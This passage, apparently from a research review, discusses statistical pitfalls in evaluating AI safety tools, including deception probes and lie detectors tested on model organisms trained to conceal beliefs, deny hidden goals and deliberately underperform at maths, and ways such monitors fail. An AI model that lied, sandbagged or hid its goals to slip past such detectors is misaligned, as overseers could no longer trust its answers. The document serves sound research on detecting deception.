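Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the reward model itself. The best-scoring recipe of the 17 gave a result of 60.4 when applied to the policy's own base, compared with 54.5 or 55.8 when it was not. But a recipe that scored eight or nine points lower on the benchmark gave 59.5 and 60.3 on the policy's own base. These results give some support for matching the base model, but almost none for using benchmark scores to choose a recipe for training.

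## Detecting and preventing the selection of favourable settings

Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several configurations for each reward model in their training experiment. Researchers who compare safety tools make many such choices, and any choice they make after seeing results can raise a tool's score.

| Choice | How it can favour a tool |
|---|---|
| Layer | The paper reports only the layer of the target model where the tool worked best |
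| Threshold or cut-off | SCR's correlation with an autoencoder's true quality changes from positive to negative as the number of latents rises |
| Prompt | The researcher rewords a monitor's instructions until it catches more |
| Judge | One red-teaming method came first under keyword matching and last under a stricter judge |
| Metric | A tool that loses on overall accuracy may win at a low false positive rate |
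| Datasets | The researcher drops a dataset as unsuitable after the tool does badly on it |
| Rival tools | The researcher tunes the new tool but runs its rivals with default settings, or omits a strong rival |

Some researchers deliberately search for settings in which their tool wins, but unintentional selection is probably more common. A researcher who sees a disappointing score looks for bugs, changes a prompt or a threshold, and stops when the score looks right. Each change may be reasonable, but the researcher never looks as hard for mistakes that raise the score. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) recommends making design and analysis choices before a study begins. It conjectures that researchers often make them afterwards, and points out that readers cannot check when the choices were made.

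### The best of ten equally good configurations

Deliberate searching and drift produce the same bias, which depends on how many results the researcher chose from and how noisy they were. Suppose a researcher tests ten configurations of a monitor on 50 items, and each configuration would catch 50% of cases in the long run. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or 7.1 percentage points. If the errors are independent and the researcher reports only the best of the ten scores, the reported score will be about 61% on average, which is 1.54 standard errors, or about 11 points, too high.

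| Configurations or tests | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | With 50 items | With 500 items | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 1.3 points | 10% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 7 points | 2.3 points | 19% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11 points | 3.4 points | 40% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 12 points | 3.9 points | 56% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 16 points | 5.0 points | 92% |

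The last column applies to independent tests in which no real difference exists. With ten tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.

Configurations usually share test items, which reduces both problems. An unusually easy set of items raises every configuration's score, so it has little effect on which one wins. If the errors of each pair of configurations correlate at r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.5, the 11 points become about 8. If the ten test statistics correlate at 0.5, the chance of a false positive falls from 40% to about 29%. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) works whatever the correlation, but the researcher has to count every test, including those the paper leaves out.

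Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much picking the best score inflates it in systems that repeatedly improve themselves. A language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, scored them on a small set of items, and kept the best if it beat the current version. Noise specific to each version made up 44% to 60% of the noise variance in a measured gain. For equally good versions, that would make the bias 66% to 77% as large as it would be if their errors were independent. In a preregistered experiment that reused the same items in every round, the final score exceeded accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 points with a set of 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with a set of 256.

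When configurations differ in quality, part of the winner's advantage is real. In Hu and Tang's tests with 16 items, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage over the average candidate on other items.

Selection can mislead even when a researcher tries only one change. Suppose the change makes a tool worse by one standard error, and the researcher keeps it only if the measured score improves. Hu and Tang calculate that, when the change is kept, its measured effect exceeds its true effect by 1.53 standard errors on average. The researcher would therefore report an average gain of about half a standard error whenever they kept this harmful change.

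A reader can also use the table to estimate how many configurations researchers would have to try for selection alone to produce a published lead. If a new tool beats a rival by 8 points on 100 items near 50% success, its lead is 1.6 times the standard error of its own score. Choosing the best of about 11 equally good configurations would produce a lead that large on average, as would choosing the best of about 50 if their errors correlated at 0.5. If a paper does not say how many configurations its researchers tried, readers cannot rule out this explanation, especially if the settings differ between datasets without a stated reason.

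### A deception probe chosen before or after the test

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared the results of choosing a tool before and after the test. The tools were linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag deceptive responses. To train a probe, they gave Gemma 2 9B an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by a factual statement, and trained the classifier to tell which instruction the model had received. They varied the wording of the instructions and wrote separate versions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Across 2,000 probes, the wording explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the layer the probe read explained 2.7%.

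They measured performance by the AUC, the area under the curve that plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Choice of probe | Mean AUC over ten deception datasets |
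|---|---|
| Default instructions from earlier work | 0.689 |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after the test | 0.797 |

Natarajan and colleagues report a gain of 0.032, which rose to 0.108 when they chose the settings after seeing the results. They label the larger figure a post hoc ceiling, so readers can see the difference.

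The gap between 0.721 and 0.797 is partly luck, but different datasets also favour different probes. Natarajan and colleagues checked this by splitting each dataset in half, choosing the best of the 16 probes on one half and ranking them again on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Its average AUC on the second half would be a fairer estimate than 0.797, but they report only its rank.

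Almost a third of the 0.108 gain comes from one dataset, on which the default probe had an AUC of 0.374 and the best probe had 0.697. An AUC below 0.5 means the default probe tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Reversing its output would raise the AUC to 0.626 without a new probe, although doing so after seeing the result would be another post hoc choice.

The validation data were also limited to 50 responses from each of three of the ten datasets. Natarajan and colleagues excluded those responses from the test, but tested the chosen probe on other responses from the same three datasets. An average over the remaining seven would better show how the probe performs on new kinds of deception. The default probe already had an AUC of 0.984 on one of the three validation datasets, so that dataset was little help in choosing between probes. More varied validation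 data might have led to a better choice.

Natarajan and colleagues argue that a developer who knows which kind of deception to look for can choose a matching probe in advance. This is legitimate because the choice uses no test results. They tested the approach by generating a separate dataset for each of 16 types of deception. The matched probe was among the best three for 8 types, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and beat the default probe for 12. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because a sign test on 12 wins out of 16 gives a p-value of 0.08 and several of the probes are near-duplicates.

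They also conclude that developers can reach the 0.797 ceiling by matching probes to datasets in advance. The experiment does not show this, because it used different datasets from the ten used to calculate that figure. A direct test would assign a probe to each of those ten datasets based only on the dataset's description, before computing the mean AUC.

### Changing which explanation method wins

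Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, searched for favourable settings to show how much these could change a result. They compared three feature-attribution methods for image classifiers: layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), saliency and KernelSHAP. They used the usual test of removing pixels, which requires a researcher to choose how many to remove at a time, what to replace them with, and whether to normalize the importance scores. Three sizes, three replacements and two normalization options, all taken from common practice, gave 18 combinations.

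The table shows their results on a dataset of chest X-rays. Lower scores are better, because removing the most important pixels first should quickly lower the classifier's confidence.

| Method | Usual settings | Settings chosen for LRP | Settings chosen for saliency | Settings chosen for KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 21.31 | 43.53 | 25.86 | 26.42 |
| Saliency | 23.28 | 47.42 | 19.61 | 19.95 |
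| KernelSHAP | 22.06 | 45.30 | 19.99 | 19.55 |

Each method ranks first under the settings chosen for it. All of these settings are common in published work, so a reviewer who saw only one column would have little reason to object.

On two of the four datasets, saliency stayed first in every combination that the search selected. However, the search may have missed some reversals because it looked for large gaps in raw scores rather than changes of winner.

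As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under all 18 combinations of settings and average the ranks. Under the usual settings, saliency came first on three of the four datasets, but its average rank over all combinations and datasets was the worst of the three methods (0.41, compared with 0.29 for LRP and 0.31 for KernelSHAP, where lower is better). The usual settings therefore made saliency look better than it did overall. The gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is much smaller than the variation between combinations, so it does not show which of the two is better.

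Averaging still relies on the researcher to decide which combinations are reasonable, and a poor choice can bias the average. The ranks also depend on which other methods are in the comparison, as they do in the Nemenyi test.

Other work on explanation methods supports the general finding. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) found that rankings on tests that remove pixels could be inconsistent when the replacement values changed, for example from random values to black. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) cites several studies in which the size of the removed patches also affected the outcome.

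### How analysis choices change benchmark agreement

Researchers who test one benchmark against another have similar freedom. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, examined three of their choices with data on more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 language models:

- The reference benchmark. Over 20 randomly chosen models, AlpacaEval 2 had a Kendall's tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but 0.57 with MT-Bench, although researchers regard both as measures of similar abilities.
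- The models. The tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the number of models in the comparison.
- The correlation coefficient. Across pairs of benchmarks, Pearson's correlation was roughly 0.86τ + 0.21. A tau of 0.6 therefore corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.73, so the same data can pass or fail a threshold of 0.7.

The choice of reference may matter even more for safety benchmarks. According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agree only weakly.

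Perlitz and colleagues recommend combining all suitable reference benchmarks into one and choosing at least ten models at random. They also recommend reporting agreement separately for models that vary widely in quality and for models of similar quality. Their software package, BenchBench, applies these recommendations and compares each benchmark's agreement with that of other benchmarks. Together, the recommendations reduced the standard deviation of the agreement scores from 0.31 to 0.10.

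This makes results more consistent and makes it harder to choose a favourable one, but a correlation over ten or twelve models is still imprecise. The relative standard is also lenient. BenchBench counts a benchmark as agreeing with the reference if its agreement score is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. If these scores were normally distributed, about 84% of benchmarks would pass, even when all of them agreed poorly with the reference.

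### Steps that prevent selection

A researcher can remove most of this bias by planning the study in the following order:

1. Set aside whole test settings before tuning anything. Holding out only some items leaves the tool tuned to the same datasets or behaviours, which was a weakness of AuditBench's development models.
2. Make every choice on the development settings, and give each tool the same number of configurations and development items. Choosing the best of ten for one tool and the best of two for an equally good rival creates a false lead of about 7 points on 50 development items. Expertise counts as well: *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (2018) recommends that a neutral research group be about equally familiar with every method.
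3. Preregister the study by publishing a dated plan that names the main comparison, metric, judge, datasets and rules for excluding data.
4. Run the chosen configurations on the test settings once and report that as the main result. Then run all the other reasonable configurations, and report the range of scores and how often each tool wins.
5. Keep a record of every run, including failed and discarded ones, with the score on each item.

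Preregistration also makes failed predictions visible. Hu and Tang's experiment confirmed their prediction that larger item sets reduce inflation, but it supported their other hypotheses only partly or not at all. For example, they predicted that stricter rules for accepting changes would improve the final result, but the rules they tested did not.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. It identified 27 private models that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. To measure the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between the two entries. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical models would score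 more than 20 points too high on average. The paper recommends permanently publishing every submitted score.

A complete record also lets a researcher estimate the bias. *SOTA or Luck?* does this for leaderboards with a bootstrap that draws fewer items than the benchmark contains:

1. Draw m of the N items with replacement. The paper uses N⁰·⁹, which is 33 for a 50-item benchmark.
2. Find the winner on the drawn items, and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the draw.
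3. Average this difference over several thousand draws and multiply by √(m/N), because smaller samples are noisier.
4. Subtract the result from the published winning score.

The correction lowered the winning scores by 3.1 and 3.9 points on two benchmarks with 50 tasks. In a split-half check on 14 benchmarks, it reduced the average error in the winning score from 2.4 to 0.7 points. It can subtract too much when one entry is clearly better than the rest, and it cannot account for configurations missing from the record.

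### When users tune their tools too

Researchers sometimes defend a tuned score on the grounds that real users will tune their tools as well. Tuning is indeed part of how many tools work in practice, but users will apply the tuned tool to new data, where it loses whatever part of its score came from luck. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define the quantity that matters to such users as

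θ(B) = E[μ(W, â(B; D))].

Here D is the development data, B is the tuning budget, and â is the configuration that the tuning procedure returns. The function μ gives that configuration's expected score on a new item W. The average is over development samples and any randomness in the tuning, so θ describes the tool together with its tuning procedure.

For a claim about new settings, a researcher can estimate this as follows:

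1. Write down the procedure that a user would follow, including the budget.
2. Leave out one setting and run the whole procedure on the others.
3. Score the resulting configuration on the setting that was left out.
4. Repeat this for every setting and average the scores.
5. Do the same for each rival tool with the same budget.

If users will have labelled examples from their own setting, the researcher should instead tune on half the items in each setting and test on the other half. Repeating either procedure with different amounts of tuning shows how much each tool needs.

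Zhang and colleagues use SIREN when rerunning the tuning would take too much compute. They tune once, fix a shortlist of configurations, and repeatedly split a separate set of items in two. They use one part to weight the configurations and the other to score them. A bootstrap over items then gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from selection but not from the original tuning run.

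Zhang and colleagues tested this with 11 open models, two subjects and two tuning methods. The winner's score on the full set of items was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and tuning method. Part of that gap comes from SIREN's weights. At the setting they used, a configuration that is 10 percentage points more accurate gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to the shortlist's plain average. When they instead chose the winner on one part of the items and scored it on the other, the average score was 0.7 to 0.9 points below the full-set winner's score. This smaller gap is a better estimate of the selection bias for a user who deploys the best configuration, as users normally would.

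These estimates are relevant only if users can tune in the same way. An auditor searching for an unknown hidden behaviour has no labelled examples of it, so they cannot obtain a score that depends on tuning on that behaviour. The held-out test set must also be large enough to give a precise estimate. Hu and Tang found that using 64 unused items removed the bias from a reported gain on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

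## Rerunning published results: monitors and lie detectors

A held-out test protects a study from lucky choices, but not from a bug in its code or from target models that happen to suit the tool. Other researchers can find those problems by rerunning the work. Reruns come in three kinds, and a failure means something different in each.

| What stays the same | What changes | What a failure shows |
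|---|---|---|
| Data and code | Nothing, or only the random seed | The published number depends on a lucky seed or on a step that the researchers did not release |
| Method and target models | Test data | The original data suited the tool, or the original estimate was high by chance |
| The claim | Target models, and usually the data too | The claim does not extend to the new models, though it may be true of the original ones |

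Reproducing a published result with the paper's original code can mislead, because faulty code gives the same wrong number every time. Researchers are more likely to catch a fault if they write their own code from the paper's description and compare the results.

### A threshold set on tokens instead of responses

Cooney and colleagues found a fault in this way in June 2026, while comparing lie detectors. They rebuilt a linear probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues had published in 2025. The probe scores every token in a response and averages those scores to get the response's score. To choose a threshold, Goldowsky-Dill's team scored responses to ordinary instructions and aimed to flag 1% of them. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at that threshold.

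Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying a step in the released code that did not match the paper. The code set the detection threshold at the 99th percentile of token scores pooled from all the ordinary responses. The paper's method first averages the token scores within each response, then sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those averages. With the paper's method, detection on the Roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

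Since detection fell, the correct threshold must be higher, which means that the original one flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. One might expect the opposite. Averages vary less than single tokens, so if all responses had the same length, the 99th percentile of the averages would usually be lower. But pooling gives long responses more weight than short ones, as this invented example shows:

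1. A researcher calibrates on 1,000 honest responses. Of these, 970 have 200 tokens each. Their averages are well below 0.3, and about 1% of their tokens score above 0.3.
2. The other 30 responses have 10 tokens each, and all of these tokens score 0.6.
3. The short responses contribute 300 of the 194,300 tokens, or 0.15%, so they barely affect the pooled 99th percentile, which is about 0.3.
4. They make up 3% of the responses, however, so a threshold of 0.3 flags 3% of honest responses instead of 1%.
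5. To flag no more than 1%, the threshold has to be above 0.6. The probe then misses every lie with an average score between 0.3 and 0.6.

Differences in length are only one possible cause. Cooney and colleagues do not identify the mechanism, but they note that the original researchers had already found these thresholds unstable, and that small changes such as the choice of layer had a large effect on detection. A 1% threshold set on 1,000 calibration responses also depends on only the ten highest scores, so the true false positive rate on similar responses could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%.

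The corrected detection rate of 73.2% is still high, and the correction covers only one dataset, so it does not show that the probe is useless. The AUC is unchanged because it does not depend on a threshold. Cooney and colleagues thank Bilal Chughtai, one of the original authors, for discussions and feedback, but this does not mean he endorses the correction.

A lie detector can rank responses well and still have a poor threshold. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. In the benchmark's hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. One probe ranked these lies well above honest answers but caught none of them at the usual threshold. A paper should therefore report the AUC, the detection rate at the chosen threshold, and the false positive rate on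 honest responses from the test data.

### Four lie detectors on new target models

The main experiment by Cooney and colleagues was a rerun of the third kind. They tested three existing approaches and one new probe on many more target models:

- A reasoning judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer without the system prompt. It rates its confidence that the model is lying from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a lie.
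- The Apollo probe is the one with the threshold error, which Cooney and colleagues corrected.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, their own, asks the model whether it lied and reads its internal activity at the yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie, and uses the probabilities of the two answers.

For the prompted test, Cooney and colleagues chose trivia questions that each model could answer and told the model either to be honest or to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, which is 0.5 for guessing. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with correlations (ρ) of 0.41 to 0.71 across up to 31 models. An interval for the lowest correlation extends from just above zero to about 0.7, and it should be wider because 17 of the 31 models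 come from Qwen and Google.

The 13 model organisms gave much worse results. The table shows the medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The results for each of the two base models differ somewhat from these prompted medians. For example, the unrelated-questions classifier scored 0.76 and 0.80. The drops are large with either set of figures.

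Part of the Apollo probe's failure comes from its threshold. Its AUC on the organisms equals that of the Did-You-Lie probe, but its balanced accuracy is 0.52, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. If it flagged 1% of honest answers, it caught only about 5% of lies. A user with some labelled examples from the same setting could choose a lower threshold and catch more.

Unlike the prompted models, the organisms learned to lie through training, and they also lie about different things. To separate the effects of these two differences, Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to make one base model behave like two of the organisms, which conceal their belief that the user is male or female. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored about 0.50, so training cannot be the main reason they fail on this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests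 that training did weaken it. That conclusion depends on one base model and two nearly identical behaviours.

The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the organisms, well below the 0.95 and 0.97 it scored on their base models in the prompted test. It was still the best of the four, but Cooney and colleagues built the organisms in a way that favoured it.

### Whether a model organism is lying

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still know that it is blue, might have come to believe that it is green, or might have learned the answer as a reflex. It is lying only in the first case, but its words can be the same in all three.

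Uncertainty about what the models believe makes both good and bad results hard to interpret. A detector that scores near chance may have missed real lies, or there may have been no lies to find. One that scores well may have detected lying or some other effect of the training. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open organisms and judged that none had strong enough evidence of belief to support confident claims about lie detection. For example, researchers had checked that the AuditBench models behaved as intended, but not what they believed.

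Errors in the labels have a similar effect. In one Liars' Bench dataset, models answer multiple-choice questions correctly under harmless wordings and wrongly under a harmful one, and the benchmark counts the wrong answers as lies. An automated check on responses from Llama 3.3 70B flagged 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels, mostly because the answer key seemed unreliable. If all the flagged labels were wrong, a perfect lie detector would have a balanced accuracy of only about 0.77, and a detector that merely recognized the harmful wording could score higher.

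Cooney and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by training models that reason openly about their hidden behaviour and then deny it in their answers. They also discarded any response in which the reasoning did not clearly show the belief. This is unavoidably circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. The trained models' beliefs can therefore be read in their reasoning, which is also the text the reasoning judge uses. On four older models that do not write out reasoning before answering, the same judge scored between 0.52 and 0.60 in the prompted test.

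Written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's answers, so Cooney and colleagues also looked for the beliefs in tasks unlike the training examples. One task was a French translation in which the verb depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms built on the newer base model matched their trained belief about gender in 78% of such cases, and those built on the older one did so in 60%. An earlier organism trained to treat users as female assumed they were male 23% of the time. Another organism, which deliberately does badly at maths in English, reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

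An auditor who uses a detector as one of several sources of evidence may only need it to react to bad behaviour. But a developer who wants to claim that a model has no hidden goal needs evidence about what the model believes, and Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot provide that evidence with high confidence.

### False clues and a larger training set

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested what eight earlier probes respond to. It asked three models to play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses from the characters and from the ordinary assistant. Many of the probes failed to separate true answers from false ones, especially when both were given under the same character's instructions.

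Three further tests looked for the clues that the probes had learned in place of truth. In each, the false answer had a property that true answers usually have:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the conversation made the false answer more probable.
- In the belief test, the model played a character who privately held the false belief.
- In the compliance test, only the false answer followed a formatting instruction, such as putting the number in square brackets.

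Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. A new probe by von Klinski and colleagues passed all three, but they designed it after seeing the failures and trained it partly on answers that conflict with instructions. This training data resembles the compliance test, so other researchers should check the probe on clues that its designers did not have in mind.

The role-play results also depend on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes. Cooney and colleagues allow that a model may sincerely adopt a character's belief, in which case the same statement is not a lie. A probe that follows the character's belief fails under the first definition but could be correct under the second.

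Al Zami and colleagues found another false clue when they extended an earlier result to a larger model. Other researchers had built a deception detector from the difference between a model's internal activity when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. The detector had transferred well between datasets on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies about knowledge (AUC 0.148). Adding characters who falsely deny knowing things improved the ranking, but mainly because the detector now responded to the wording of a denial. Checking whether an answer denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916 on the same dataset, without access to the model's internal activity.

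In October, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, far more varied data than earlier probes had used. After removing the written reasoning, they tested the probes on seven of the organisms from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. The AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five organisms, 81% and 83% on the two that conceal a belief about gender, and 63% on the one that does badly at maths.

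These results do not contradict the earlier ones, because the probes are different tools. But the larger training set may not explain the improvement on these organisms. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used a more complex probe and compared its scores for "yes" and "no" answers to a follow-up question about truthfulness. They removed doubtful cases by keeping only the lies that a reasoning monitor flagged and the honest denials that it did not. A much simpler method that needs no training data did as well. It uses the probability that the model itself assigns to admitting the lie, and its median AUC was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the main probe.

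Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe's apparent failure on the maths organism was correct, because the model may not believe that it has a hidden goal when someone asks about it. When they put an example of the behaviour in the conversation, the AUC rose to 93%. Yet the same type of organism reasoned about doing badly on 94% of new maths questions. Both findings can be true if the belief is active when the model solves a problem but absent when it answers questions about itself. Still, a researcher who questions the labels after a failure should run the same checks on the successes.

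### Rerunning TASTE on newer models

The ground truth can also be expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge AI safety research, using 92 pairs of research proposals. For each pair, the correct answer is the proposal that an experienced researcher strongly preferred. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Claude Fable 5.

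With 92 independent pairs, the 95% interval for that 60% would be about 50% to 70%. The true interval is probably wider, because the pairs reuse 50 proposals, some of them in as many as ten pairs. The 60% is also the highest score among the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the highest score would have averaged about 60%. Fable 5's accuracy did rise from 48% with little reasoning effort to 60% with the most, which is some evidence of ability. The gap between the best model and the experts is better established than any ranking of the models. It is 17 points, with an interval of about 4 to 30 if the two are treated as independent samples.

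If newer models scored near chance on a rerun of the benchmark, comparing the separate scores could not show that they judge research less well than Fable 5. All the models judge the same pairs, so the right comparison uses the pairs on which two models disagree. Suppose an older model gets 55 of 92 pairs right and a newer one gets 46. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Pairs that only the older model gets right | Pairs that only the newer model gets right | 95% interval for the older model's lead | p-value |
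|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 2 to 18 points | 0.04 |
| 27 | 18 | −4 to 24 points | 0.23 |

The scores are 60% and 50% in both rows, but only the first row is good evidence of a difference. A rerun should therefore publish every model's answer to every pair. It should also include at least one of the original models, to check that the prompts and settings reproduce the original score.

A score below 50% may have a cause besides bad luck. On 92 independent pairs, a model would be significantly worse than guessing if it got 36 or fewer right (39%). Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to pick the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues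 removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. A newer model could score below chance for the same reason, so its score might reflect how it responds to the instructions more than how well it judges research.

The labels also have limits. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

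### Comparing the original result with the rerun

People often say that a result failed to replicate when the original was statistically significant and the rerun was not. This is the mistake of comparing two significance labels instead of testing the difference. Suppose that one lie detector beats another by 8 points in the original study, with an interval of 1 to 15, and by 5 points in an independent rerun, with an interval of −2 to 12. The comparison takes three steps:

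1. Divide half the width of each interval by 1.96 to get the standard errors, which are both 3.6 points.
2. Combine them as √(3.6² + 3.6²), which gives 5.1 points for the difference between the two results.
3. Subtract the results and add and subtract 1.96 combined standard errors. The difference is 3 points, with an interval of −7 to 13.

The rerun is consistent with the original. Averaging the two gives a lead of 6.5 points with an interval of about 1.5 to 11.5, so the supposed failure strengthens the evidence for a lead. But if the researchers selected the original estimate from several, it may still be too high, and the rerun alone is the safer estimate.

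The standard errors have to match the kind of rerun. If only the seed changed, they should reflect the spread between repeated runs. If the target models changed, the researcher has to resample models or behaviours. When both results use the same items, the researcher should compute the difference between them on each resample. Al Zami and colleagues compare detectors this way, scoring every detector on the same 1,000 resamples. They count a difference only if its interval excludes zero, and otherwise call the detectors tied.

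Similar scores don't prove that two probes are equally good, but a rerun by Cooney and colleagues comes close to ruling out an improvement from more varied training data. They retrained the Apollo probe on the deception data from Natarajan and colleagues, and published both versions' balanced accuracy on 32 models. Accuracy rose on 10 models, fell on 19 and stayed the same on 3. The average change, calculated from those scores, is −1.8 points, with a paired interval of −3.6 to about 0. The interval should be somewhat wider because many of the models are related, but a gain of even 2 points on this test is unlikely.

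## How many tools, settings, seeds and test items to plan for

A researcher planning a meta-evaluation should first write down the claim they hope to publish, because the counts that matter depend on the claim. A claim that a benchmark predicts usefulness depends mainly on the number of tools. A claim that tool A beats tool B on new target models depends on the number of settings, and a claim that a training method produces better monitors depends on the number of training runs. Extra test items help most when the claim is limited to the settings in the study.

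According to *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, two language models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of similar questions. A study can therefore be large enough to support a claim about the benchmark but too small to support one about the wider population.

### Tools needed to test a benchmark

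Rearranging the earlier formula for the smallest detectable correlation gives the approximate number of tools needed for 80% power in a two-sided test at 5%:

n = 3 + (2.80 / arctanh ρ)².

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. Detecting a true correlation of 0.8 takes about 10 tools, and detecting one of 0.4 takes about 47. MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests* cites a simpler and more cautious rule, 8/ρ², which gives 13 and 50 tools.

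Both formulas are for Pearson's correlation. Rank correlations are slightly noisier, and the exact test for ten tools requires an observed ρ of at least 0.648. With those adjustments, ten tools give about 77% power to detect a true correlation of 0.8, and eleven give about 82%.

Noisy scores further increase the number of tools needed. If the benchmark and the criterion have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.6, and the researcher needs 20 tools instead of 10. All these figures assume that the tools are unrelated.

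Ten tools may be enough to show that a strong correlation is not zero, but they don't measure it well. The Fisher interval around an observed ρ of 0.8 would run from 0.24 to 0.96. To plan for an interval of width w, Bonett and Wright give the approximation

n = 4(1 + ρ²/2)(1 − ρ²)²(1.96/w)² + 3.

For ρ = 0.8, this gives about 32 tools for an interval 0.3 wide and 69 for one 0.2 wide. These numbers are slightly too low because the formula treats the interval as symmetric. Bonett and Wright correct for this by computing the actual Fisher width w₀ at that sample size, then multiplying n − 3 by (w₀/w)². Their table lists the exact requirements as 35 and 72 tools.

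Estimating a weaker correlation with the same precision takes more tools. An interval 0.3 wide requires 86 tools when ρ is 0.6 and 132 when ρ is 0.4. Switching to Kendall's tau does not help much. For normally distributed scores, a ρ of 0.8 corresponds to a tau of about 0.6, which also requires 35 tools for an interval of that width.

### Settings and runs needed to compare two tools

When two tools run on the same settings and items, the variance of the average lead has three parts:

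variance = σ²ₛ/S + σ²ᵣ/(SR) + σ²ᵢ/(SI).

S is the number of settings, R the number of runs per setting and I the number of items per setting. A run is one pass over all of a setting's items. The three standard deviations describe how much the lead varies between settings (σₛ), between runs in the same setting (σᵣ) and between items in the same setting (σᵢ). Adding settings reduces all three parts because S divides each of them.

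A hypothetical study has 14 settings and 16 runs per setting, the numbers of behaviours and of investigations per target model that Sheshadri and colleagues used. If the lead has a standard deviation of 15 points across settings and 10 points across runs, and each setting has enough items to make their contribution to the error negligible, the standard error is √(225/14 + 100/224), or 4.1 points.

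| Settings | Runs per setting | Standard error, in points | Smallest lead detectable with 80% power, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 | 4.1 | 11.4 |
| 14 | 32 | 4.0 | 11.3 |
| 28 | 16 | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| 73 | 16 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

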